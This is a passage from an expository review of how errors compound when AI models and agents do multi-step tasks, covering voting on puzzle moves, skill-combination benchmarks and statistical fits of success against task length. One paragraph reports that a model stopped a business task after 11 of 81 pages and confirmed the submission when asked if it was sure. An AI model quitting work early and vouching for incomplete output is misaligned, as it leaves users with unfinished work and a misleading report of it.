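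Checkers also make mistakes, and these matter most on hard steps because most of the answers being checked are wrong. Suppose a model gets a step right 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones. Only 34% of the accepted answers are then right. This rises to 84% if the checker accepts 1% of the wrong answers, and to 98% if it accepts 0.1%. *Odds Law* gives the rule behind these figures. Each independent check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the check's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. In this example, two independent checks that each accept 10% of wrong answers therefore work as well as one that accepts 1%.

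A program can catch errors without having the solution. In the word-sorting task, a valid answer must contain exactly the words in the input. Li and Li discarded answers that didn't, and accuracy after voting rose from 74.2% to 92.2% on 384 new inputs. The filter corrected the answers for 69 inputs and made none wrong. Similarly, a program that counted the pieces of each color would catch the typical copying errors in Checkers Jumping. If a move succeeded 32% of the time and the program rejected every wrong board, ten tries would produce a correct move in 98% of cases.

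### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used voting to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning. Each call proposed one move, following a strategy given in the prompt, and the system accepted the first move to lead by three votes at each step. It made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

They chose the three-vote lead by first measuring the model's error rate on a sample of moves. If a model makes each of $s$ moves correctly with probability $p$ and a lead of $k$ votes decides each one, the chance of a perfect run is

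$$P=\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

The model's error rate was about one in a thousand. With $p$ at 99.9%, taking a single answer per move has practically no chance of getting through a million moves without an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so voting can handle very long tasks with a reasonable amount of compute as long as every step is fairly easy.

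The formula assumes that all moves are equally hard and that errors are independent. Both assumptions held quite well. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few moves had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one of them took 18 rounds to settle.

Errors also clustered in answers that were long or badly formatted. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. The system therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or reached 750 tokens, and asked the model again. When the researchers instead repaired the formatting and allowed longer answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would have been if errors were independent.

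Meyerson and colleagues warned that a single step with an unusually high error rate could make a long task fail. By their formula, if the model had been right only 40% of the time on one of the million moves and had given the same wrong answer the rest of the time, the chance of a perfect run would have been at most 23%.

### Why the same method stalls on Checkers Jumping

Pushkin and Abbé tried the same rule, a lead of three votes, on Checkers Jumping. They also tested their own method, which adds lookahead. The table gives the share of runs in which the model solved the whole puzzle.

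| Model | Checkers of each color | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Lookahead and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

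Voting helped a great deal on some of these puzzles but not at all on others, where the model kept making the same mistake. On two of o4-mini's hardest moves with 13 checkers of each color, 50 tries at each move produced only two different answers, split 34 to 16 on one and 33 to 17 on the other. This is close to the two-answer case, in which voting has a threshold at 50%. If the model usually gets a move wrong, taking more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

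The results for o4-mini with 11 checkers of each color also suggest that a few moves are harder than the rest. If all 143 moves were equally hard, a 14% success rate would mean that the model got each one right 98.6% of the time. Voting would then have raised the success rate on the whole puzzle above 99.9%, but the actual rate with voting was 76%. If the model instead got six or seven moves right about 74% of the time and always got the others right, its success rates with and without voting would be close to those observed.

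GPT-5.2's results are even harder to explain by compounding. With voting, it solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each color, all of those with 14, none with 15 and 96% with 16. If every step were equally difficult, longer puzzles would always be harder. A few difficult board positions that occur only at some sizes could produce this pattern.

### Looking a few moves ahead

In the lookahead method, the model first answers eight times for the current move alone. If all eight answers agree, the system accepts that move. If they don't, the model writes sequences of eight moves, one starting from the current position and one from each of the two positions before it (three for GPT-5.2). Each sequence counts as one vote on the current move, and the model keeps producing sequences until one answer leads by three votes.

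Starting earlier helped GPT-5.2 on its hardest move with 15 checkers of each color. It got that move right 50% of the time when it began its sequence there, 74% of the time when it began one move earlier, and every time when it began two or three moves earlier. The average over the four starting points is 81%, well above the threshold for voting.

Lookahead slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy per move but raised its accuracy on the hardest moves. Success on whole puzzles rose because the hardest moves had been causing most of the failures. In a puzzle with no hard step, the extra errors on easy moves could outweigh any gain, though lookahead did at least as well as voting alone on every puzzle in the table.

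The method can also miss errors because it looks ahead only when the first eight answers disagree. If a model gave the same wrong answer for a move 90% of the time, all eight answers would be that wrong one 43% of the time, and the system would accept it.

### Hard steps differ between models

Pushkin and Abbé also compared where different models went wrong on the puzzle with 13 checkers of each color. For each model, they calculated the share of its errors that fell on each move. They measured the difference between two models as the share of errors that would have to shift to other moves for the two distributions to match. Every pair of models differed more than separate sets of runs by the same model did. Two of o4-mini's hardest moves were 150 and 168 out of 195, while two of GPT-5.2's were 16 and 17.

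Both models had the same puzzle and rules, so the task alone doesn't determine which step is hardest. The step that limits one model may not limit the next, even if the next model fails the whole task just as often. If the next model has different hard steps, fixing the known ones may help less than expected.

Pushkin and Abbé point out that these differences could be useful, because one model may be reliable where another is not. Suppose one model gets a certain move right 30% of the time and another 90% of the time. If each supplies half the votes, 60% of the votes are right on average, so with enough votes the majority will usually be right. Without a checker, the weaker model alone would fail however many votes it cast. The researchers suggest combining models this way but didn't test it.

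These experiments can't show how quickly success at a hard move rises with scale, because they varied the size of the puzzle much more than the size of the model. With 13 checkers of each color and voting, o4-mini completed none of its runs and GPT-5.2 completed 20%, but the two models differ in much more than training compute, and newer models have since overtaken both. The low reasoning effort may also have made some moves harder than necessary. Measuring how success at a single move changes with scale would require testing the same moves, in the same notation and at the same reasoning effort, on a series of models that differ mainly in scale.

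## Benchmarks that compare combined tasks with their component skills

Few tasks have rules that let a program check every step, as the puzzles do. For other tasks, researchers often test a model on separate skills and then on tasks that need several of them at once. The gap between success on the hardest skill and success on the combined task measures how much compounding, or the work of combining the skills, adds to the failures.

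### Seven skills and seven pairs

*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CrossEval, a benchmark first released in 2024. It covers seven skills (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use and work with long documents) and seven pairs of skills. For instance, a question about the ten-year trend in Tokyo's rainfall needs both web browsing and reasoning. Annotators wrote or translated 100 prompts for each skill and each pair, 1,400 in all, with the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts in every set. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the answers of 17 models from 1 to 5, guided by sample answers that experts had already rated. The researchers converted the average ratings to a scale from 1 to 100.

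In 58 cases, a model's scores on the two skills in a pair differed by more than three points. The combined score was lower than both individual scores in 38 of these cases. In the other 20, it fell between them, closer to the lower one. Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 66.2 on reasoning, 61.8 on images and 53.8 on prompts that needed both.

The researchers also had GPT-4o write instructions meant to raise one skill at a time in two models. Claude 3 Haiku was weaker at images than at reasoning. Instructions about images raised its image score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4, and its combined score rose by 4.6. Instructions about reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points and lowered its image score by 1.0, and its combined score fell by 3.5. In nine of the ten cases where one skill improved and the other declined, the combined score changed in the same direction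 as the score for the weaker skill.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception. Its image score rose by 6.2 points, but its combined score stayed flat. Its reasoning score fell by 3.3 points, and reasoning was now the weaker of the two skills. Under the minimum rule, the combined score could still have risen by about three points.

### How well the label fits

Under the minimum rule, a combined score would equal the score on the weaker skill, so the rule doesn't explain the 38 combined scores that are lower than the scores on both skills. Some of the shortfall could come from compounding failures, because the stronger skill also fails sometimes. Using two skills together may also be harder than using each alone.

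CrossEval can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because its scores are graded ratings. An answer that gets one of two parts right may be rated 3, but it would be a failure if success required both parts. The product rule applies to success rates, so multiplying two CrossEval scores means little. The differences are also small. The averages of 65.7 for single skills and 58.7 for pairs correspond to about 3.6 and 3.3 on the original five-point scale. If ratings typically vary by about one point on that scale between prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points out of 100, nearly as large as the gap used to decide which skill counts as weaker.

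The larger problem is that most of the combined prompts were new and may have been harder or easier than the single-skill prompts. All 11 counted scores for coding with long documents were lower than the scores for either skill alone. All six scores for tool use with coding or reasoning were higher than the score for the weaker skill, which was always tool use. If the prompts had been comparable, the combined scores could not have exceeded the weaker skill's score, so the prompts for tool use alone probably demanded more of that skill than the combined prompts did.

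Two of the pairs avoid this problem because their prompts are Spanish translations of the reasoning and image prompts. The average reasoning score fell by only 1.6 points in Spanish across the 17 models, and the average image score fell by 0.6 points across the 12 models with image scores. Most of the models were better at Spanish than at reasoning or images, so these results are close to what the minimum rule predicts. They suggest that harder prompts caused some of the larger drops in other pairs, although Spanish may just be an easy skill to add.

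### When combining tasks adds errors

Tasks with a single correct answer allow a direct test of the product rule. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) linked pairs of grade-school word problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. Most models solved a smaller share of pairs than the product of their success rates on the separate problems. In four model families, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's. Some models got the first problem wrong more often because a second one followed it, and others solved the first and then missed details in the second.

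*R-HORIZON* (2025) extended this to longer chains. The table compares its results on AIME, a mathematics competition, with the product rule's predictions, which assume for simplicity that every problem in the chain has the average single-problem success rate.

| Model and exam | One problem | Five problems, product rule | Five problems, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
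| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |

The same Qwen model nearly matched the product rule on one exam but reached less than half the product on the other. On the chains of web-service tasks discussed earlier, success was well above the product. Shared causes of failure raise combined success relative to the product, while the added difficulty of combining skills lowers it, so comparing success with the product shows only the net effect.

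Training can make a model better at combining skills while barely changing how well it performs each one. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 93.6% of single problems from a mathematics test but only 11.8% of chains of eight problems. After further training on single problems, it solved 95.6% of them and 8.4% of the chains. After training on chains of four instead, it solved 94.6% of single problems and 50.6% of the chains of eight.

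Combining tasks can lower accuracy even when the tasks don't depend on each other. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. With ten hard science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy per question fell by about 7 percentage points. If accuracy per question fell from 99% to 92%, for example, the chance of getting all ten right would fall from 90% to 43%, assuming independent errors.

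The researchers traced the loss to shorter reasoning. As the number of questions grew, models wrote less about each one, reducing their reasoning by roughly the same proportion on every question. At the median rate measured, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models still answer the questions that need little reasoning, but they tend to fail those that need a lot. A given model failed largely the same questions across groups of different sizes, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation between models was only 0.24. A question that a model always answers correctly alone can therefore become its weakest link in a longer task.

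### Supplying solved steps

Testing skills separately can miss problems that appear only in context. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task whole and solves part of it for the model being tested. A larger model splits each question into at most six steps, then rewrites it with the first step solved, the first two solved, and so on. In one question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She uses three for breakfast and four for baking, and sells the rest for $2 each. The first rewrite states that she uses seven eggs, and the second adds that nine are left to sell. If a model fails the original question and the first rewrite but solves the second, the researchers call those two steps the bottleneck, because they are the smallest set of solved steps that lets the model answer correctly.

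They tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On Math-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, the most common bottleneck was translating a word problem into algebra. Depending on the model, this was the only skill it needed help with in 41 to 63 questions. No other skill was the sole bottleneck in more than 29. Every model failed at least 414 of the 773 questions, so the algebra bottleneck accounts for at most about 15% of any model's failures. On GSM8K, the grade-school problems that Hosseini and colleagues had linked in pairs, no skill was clearly the most common bottleneck.

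The bottlenecks on date and time questions varied greatly between models. The table covers 61 questions, each of which requires a unit conversion, two duration calculations, another conversion and an answer in a set format.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with help | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion | 21% | 79% | 0% |
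| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Granite 3.3, 2 billion | 10% | 59% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Size alone doesn't explain the order, since the smaller Qwen model beat two models more than twice its size. The last column counts questions that a model failed even when it was given every step except the last. The model may be unable to do that step or to use the results it was given.

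The method tends to attribute failures to early steps because it always supplies steps from the beginning. If only the third step is hard, the method counts the first two as part of the bottleneck as well. This may have inflated the count for translation into algebra, which usually comes early.

Compounding can also look like a bottleneck in this test. Suppose a question has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success. After a failed attempt, supplying the first answer leaves four steps, and a fresh attempt gets all four right 41% of the time. The test would then classify the first step as the bottleneck in 41% of failures, even though all five are equally hard. An and colleagues checked that the rewording wasn't responsible for the gains by replacing the supplied answers with placeholders. Models then solved only about 12% of the questions that the real answers had enabled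 them to solve. But models given placeholders still had to complete all the original steps, so this check doesn't rule out compounding.

The interaction between steps was clearer on scheduling questions. The larger Qwen model solved 22% of the questions it had failed when it was given the times when two people were both free, and 44% when it was also given the number of possible meeting slots. Separate tests of skills were less informative. Models scored only 11% to 29% at extracting the quantities from a word problem, yet solved 78% to 94% of the full GSM8K questions. The extraction test was probably a poor measure of what the full questions require.

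### Partial and full success in business tasks

In longer tasks, comparing partial with full success can help show whether a model failed at one hard step or at many. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Each task consists of many local goals, such as repairing a device or publishing a page, and later goals often use the results of earlier ones. The researchers measured the share of local goals a model met and whether it completed the whole task. They grouped tasks by workload, which is the amount of text a reference program exchanged with its tools while completing the task. Workloads were at most about 64,000 tokens in the smallest group and about a million in the largest.

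The table gives results for Grok 4.6, the best of the five models overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest. The last column can be calculated from the two before it, because every successful run meets all its local goals.

| Model | Workload, tokens | Local goals met | Whole tasks completed | Local goals met in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 64,000 | 95.5% | 90.0% | 55% |
| Grok 4.6 | 256,000 | 89.2% | 74.8% | 57% |
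| Grok 4.6 | 1 million | 73.4% | 52.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64,000 | 80.9% | 51.4% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 256,000 | 56.2% | 10.5% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 million | 34.1% | 1.9% | 33% |

On the larger tasks, failed runs typically left about half or more of their local goals unmet. Of all 5,250 runs, only 11 met every local goal and still failed the task. This is evidence against a single hard step at the end causing most failures, because failed runs would then have met nearly all their local goals.

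The failures weren't independent either. The largest tasks contain dozens or hundreds of local goals in most settings. A model with an independent 73.4% chance of meeting each of 50 goals would almost never complete a task, yet Grok completed more than half. Its failures were concentrated in some runs and settings. At the largest workload, it completed every document task but no research or manufacturing tasks.

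Early stopping was one common cause of failure. At the largest workload, 54% of the failed final answers with full measurements came from runs that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their permitted tool calls left, compared with 2.4% at the smallest workload. In one document task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its answer after finishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of 1,715 permitted calls, then confirmed it when asked whether it was sure. A model that stops early fails every remaining goal at once, even though continuing to work isn't one of the task's listed steps.

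A completion rate of zero can also result from quite different failures. On the largest finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of local goals but completed no task. Each of these tasks contains 480 to 1,152 packages of work, so at that rate about 70 to 160 packages would remain incorrect or unfinished. That looks more like many failures than one, although one wrong choice of input can spoil several later results. On the largest field-maintenance tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed none, but it met only 4.6% of local goals, compared with 98.6% on the smallest.

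In the social media setting, one kind of step failed repeatedly. Models ran a script correctly and submitted its output, but the next operation sometimes rejected it. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% at the smallest workload to 16.5% at the largest. Most rejections involved missing historical sources or out-of-date audience figures, because the models had given working scripts the wrong inputs.

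The limiting factor may be outside the model. Liu and colleagues reran 50 finance tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and view of the task. Success rose from 18% to 84%. The new harness changed both the tool interface and the handling of long histories, so the experiment can't show which of these had limited the model's performance.

### Combined tasks across model sizes

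Comparisons like these can help identify what limits a particular model now. They provide less evidence about how suddenly success would rise if that limit disappeared, because few of them test one family of models at several sizes. CrossEval includes Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On coding with long documents, they scored 45.1, 50.5 and 54.6, while their scores on the weaker of the two skills were 55.1, 65.5 and 69.2. The combined score rose gradually, and more slowly than the score on the weaker skill.

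In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) asked models two-step questions, such as the birth year of a book's author given the book's title, and also tested each step separately. The models had to answer without writing down the intermediate result. When Llama 3 models could do both steps separately, they still failed the combined question 72% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 39% of the time at 405 billion. For OLMo 2 models, this failure rate fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. The gains shrank as models grew, and the two largest Llama models did equally well.

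This is a very gradual improvement. Llama 3's success rate on these questions rose from 28% to 61% as the number of parameters grew 405-fold. At that pace on a logistic curve, going from 10% to 90% would take more than a hundred-million-fold increase in parameters. But these figures average four kinds of question, so they could hide a sharp rise on one of them.

Reasoning before answering may matter more than model size on combined questions. GPT-4o failed 49% of the combined questions whose steps it answered correctly on their own, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, failed 18%. The models also differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed.

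A model may answer a two-step question without doing both steps. When Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, they could often detect the intermediate answer before the final one. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no trace of the director's name. If the model had learned to go straight from film to year, its ability to name directors would not limit its success on these questions.

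## Statistical fits of agent success to task length

The evidence in this section is cruder than in the last, because it records only the length of each task and whether a model completed it. The way success falls as tasks get longer might show whether models fail long tasks because of many small risks or one hard step. Toby Ord, Jacob Hilton and Gus Hamilton each fitted a different statistical model of this fall to the same source of data.

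That source is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, run each AI agent several times on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success against human working time. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The suite later grew from 170 tasks to 228, the longest of which took people up to 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's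 Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The fits below all use the earlier suites.

### A constant chance of failing

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where minutes count human working time. If the agent's horizon is $h$ and the task's length is $t$, the chance of success is

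$$P = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent's success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The rate falls to 25% at two horizons and 12.5% at three. Radioactive decay follows the same curve, and Ord calls the horizon the agent's half-life.

This is the product rule with equal steps. It gives the same answer whether an hour's work is counted as one step or six ten-minute steps. Ord took the reasonably good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

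The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data combined people of different ability.

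Ord also pointed out that cutting the failure rate by some factor throughout a task lengthens every horizon by the same factor, whatever the curve's shape. The 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days respectively, so progress seems to have moved the curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape much.

### A task as hard as its hardest subtask

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton reasoned that a longer task has more subtasks and is therefore more likely to include a particularly hard one. As a crude approximation, he assumed that a task is exactly as hard as its hardest subtask.

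To turn this into a formula, Hilton draws $n_T$ random numbers for task $T$, one for the difficulty of each subtask. He then draws $n_M$ numbers from the same distribution for model $M$, where a more capable model gets more draws. The model completes the task if its largest number exceeds the task's largest number. Each of the $n_M+n_T$ numbers is equally likely to be the largest of all, and $n_M$ of them belong to the model, so

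$$P = \frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}.$$

A model with 30 draws completes 75% of tasks with 10 subtasks, 50% of those with 30 and 25% of those with 90. The distribution's shape doesn't affect these percentages as long as there are no ties.

If the number of subtasks is proportional to the task's length, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln h-\ln t)}}.$$

Hilton's model predicts that an agent's success rate follows a logistic curve in the natural logarithm of task length, with a slope of 1 for every AI model. METR also fits a logistic curve, but estimates the slope from the data.

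Hilton checked the prediction by running METR's own code on its original data:

| Fitted slope | Agents |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | Humans |
| 0.71 to 0.80 | GPT-2, o1, GPT-4 (November 2023), Claude 3 Opus, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 0.81 to 0.95 | GPT-3, GPT-4 (two other versions), GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-preview |
| 1.01 to 1.13 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 |

The slopes for the 14 AI models average 0.86, and only two are above 1. Hilton suggested that errors in the measured task lengths had flattened the slopes. METR (2026) later estimated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Errors of that size would flatten a true slope of 1 to roughly 0.9, so they could explain part of the gap between the measured slopes and 1, but probably not the slopes near 0.7.

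Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The fitted curve became much steeper, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The slope can therefore depend heavily on a few failures that may be unrelated to hard subtasks.

The prediction of a common slope has held up better. METR tested about a dozen ways of fitting the curve on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models predicted those results best. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that a shared slope did better than separate ones on nearly every measure. But Ord's curve also has the same shape for every model, so a common slope is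 not evidence for Hilton's explanation over Ord's.

### The exchange between Ord and Hilton

Hilton thought neither model was perfect. The constant-failure model leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and his own model leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. He wrote that an ideal model would assume that longer tasks have both more subtasks and harder ones, but that it would need more free parameters than such noisy data could support.

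Ord replied that he liked the random difficulties but found it odd to compare the highest number drawn for the agent with the highest drawn for the task. He proposed instead that the agent take on the subtasks one by one in "a gauntlet of challenges of varying difficulty". Each subtask has its own chance of success $p_i$, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the agent's skill, and the chance of completing the task is the product of the $p_i$. If all the $p_i$ are equal, this is Ord's original model. If one is far lower than the rest, the hardest subtask determines the outcome. Ord didn't know what curve the general case would produce.

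If each subtask's success probability $p_i$ is drawn independently from the same distribution with mean $\bar p$, then average success on tasks with $n$ subtasks is $\bar p^{\,n}$. This is the same curve that a constant failure rate produces, however much the subtasks differ.

Suppose one agent always succeeds at 93.3% of subtasks and can't do the other 6.7% at all. Half of all ten-subtask tasks contain no impossible subtask, so the agent always completes those and never completes the rest. A second agent has a 93.3% chance of success at every subtask, so it completes each ten-subtask task half the time. A graph of average success against task length would be identical for the two agents, even though the first fails only because some subtasks are impossible for it and the second fails only by chance.

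The gauntlet of subtasks produces a different curve only if the subtasks are linked in some way, for example because some tasks are difficult throughout or because longer tasks contain harder kinds of subtask. In the same reply, Ord described a constant failure rate as a first approximation and a null hypothesis for comparing other statistical models, and he expected one of them to fit better eventually.

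### A failure rate that falls with length

Gus Hamilton (2026) kept Ord's approach but allowed the failure rate to change over the course of a task. He used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines last. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

$$P = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With $k=1$, this is Ord's model. The failure rate rises with time if $k$ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if $k$ is below 1, as it does for diseases that are most dangerous in infancy. At $k=0.6$, the failure rate drops by 24% each time the length covered so far doubles.

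Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model and for humans, at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Larger, more capable models failed less throughout, but $k$ was not clearly related to model size. Hamilton interpreted the human figure to mean that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while AI models keep a higher background rate of failure. He also warned that he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data.

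The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fitted better for seven models, and the logistic fitted slightly better overall. In METR's later comparison on tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull did about as well as most of the logistic versions.

Hamilton's analysis changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he wrote that AI agents probably don't have a constant failure rate. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse. He was convinced because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6 by his reading. He was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated $k$ similar to that of other AI models, since its very long 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon are what a low, human-like $k$ would produce.

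Hamilton's and Hilton's numbers largely describe the same feature of the data. At the 50% point, Weibull curves with $k=0.6$ and $k=0.37$ are as steep as logistic curves with slopes of 0.83 and 0.51. These slopes are close to Hilton's figures for AI models and humans, respectively. A constant failure rate corresponds to a slope of about 1.4, which is steeper than any of the 15 slopes Hilton fitted.

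### What the three models predict

The table shows success rates at several task lengths for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| | Constant failure | Hardest subtask | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 33% | 35% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 9% | 6% |
| Slope at the horizon, per doubling of length | 24 points | 17 points | 14 points |
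| Increase in length from 90% to 10% success | 22-fold | 81-fold | 171-fold |

The fitted curves nearly agree in the middle, where METR has the most informative data, and differ most on very long tasks, of which METR has few. They also diverge at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, and that which is right can't be determined from the data.

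Success falls more gently with task length in the hardest-subtask model than in Ord's constant-failure-rate model. The difficulty of the hardest subtask varies between tasks, so some short tasks contain a very hard subtask and some long tasks don't. This spreads failures over a wider range of lengths. If the hardest subtask were equally hard in all tasks of a given length, the slope at the horizon would be 24 percentage points per doubling, as in Ord's model.

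The random numbers drawn for the model matter just as much. Suppose instead that the model has a fixed level of skill and can do a share $F$ of all possible subtasks. It then completes a task with $n_T$ subtasks only if all of them fall within that share, which happens with probability $F^{n_T}$. This is the constant-failure curve, with its slope of 24 points. The gentler slope of 17 points requires variation in both the tasks and the model.

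Each curve also implies how fast success should rise on tasks of a fixed length as horizons grow. If horizons double every 3.6 months, average success on such tasks would go from 10% to 90% in about 16 months under constant failure and 23 months in the hardest-subtask model. The ratio of these times is the same as the ratio of the 10%-to-90% widths for many equal steps and for one hard step when success is plotted against scale on a logarithmic axis. These figures are averages over many tasks, so success on any one task could still jump.

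### Why the fits can't settle the mechanism

A falling failure rate in the Weibull fit doesn't show that agents become more reliable as they work, because METR's data give the outcome of each whole run and Hamilton compared short tasks with different, longer ones. He acknowledged that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in these data.

Ord had also suggested, in a footnote to his 2025 essay, that each task may have its own constant failure rate per minute, higher for some tasks than for others. The long tasks that agents complete would then mostly be those with low rates, and average success would fall more slowly with task length than a single constant rate predicts.

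Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks of every length and four hours on the other half. Its overall horizon is then about 1.2 hours. It succeeds on 35% of tasks twice that long and 6% of tasks ten times that long. These rates match the Weibull predictions in the table, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant during each task.

The same kind of mixture can produce Hilton's curve. If failure rates $r$ vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with an average of $1/h$, average success is

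$$\int_0^\infty h e^{-hr}\,e^{-rt}\,dr = \frac{h}{h+t},$$

which is his formula. A perfect fit to the hardest-subtask curve could therefore come from tasks in which no subtask is harder than the others.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information than the fitted curves do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only 3% of the time. Across all their AI models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome throughout. They would have expected about 60% if an AI model's chance of success depended only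 on task length and its runs were independent.

Tasks of the same length thus differ greatly in how hard they are for a given model, which is evidence against the simplest picture of equal random risks. A task that an agent always fails may well contain a step the agent can't do, but it may instead be difficult throughout, or the time humans take on it may be a misleading measure of its difficulty. Six failures in a row also don't prove that an agent can't do a task, since an agent with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all six runs 74% of the time.

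Human time is also an imperfect measure of the number of steps. Nguyen and Fithian used all 26 AI models' results to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. All three statistical models assume that success falls steadily with task length, so none predicts this flat stretch. The link between human time and success can be even weaker outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks from its main analysis if human time predicted success too poorly for most models.

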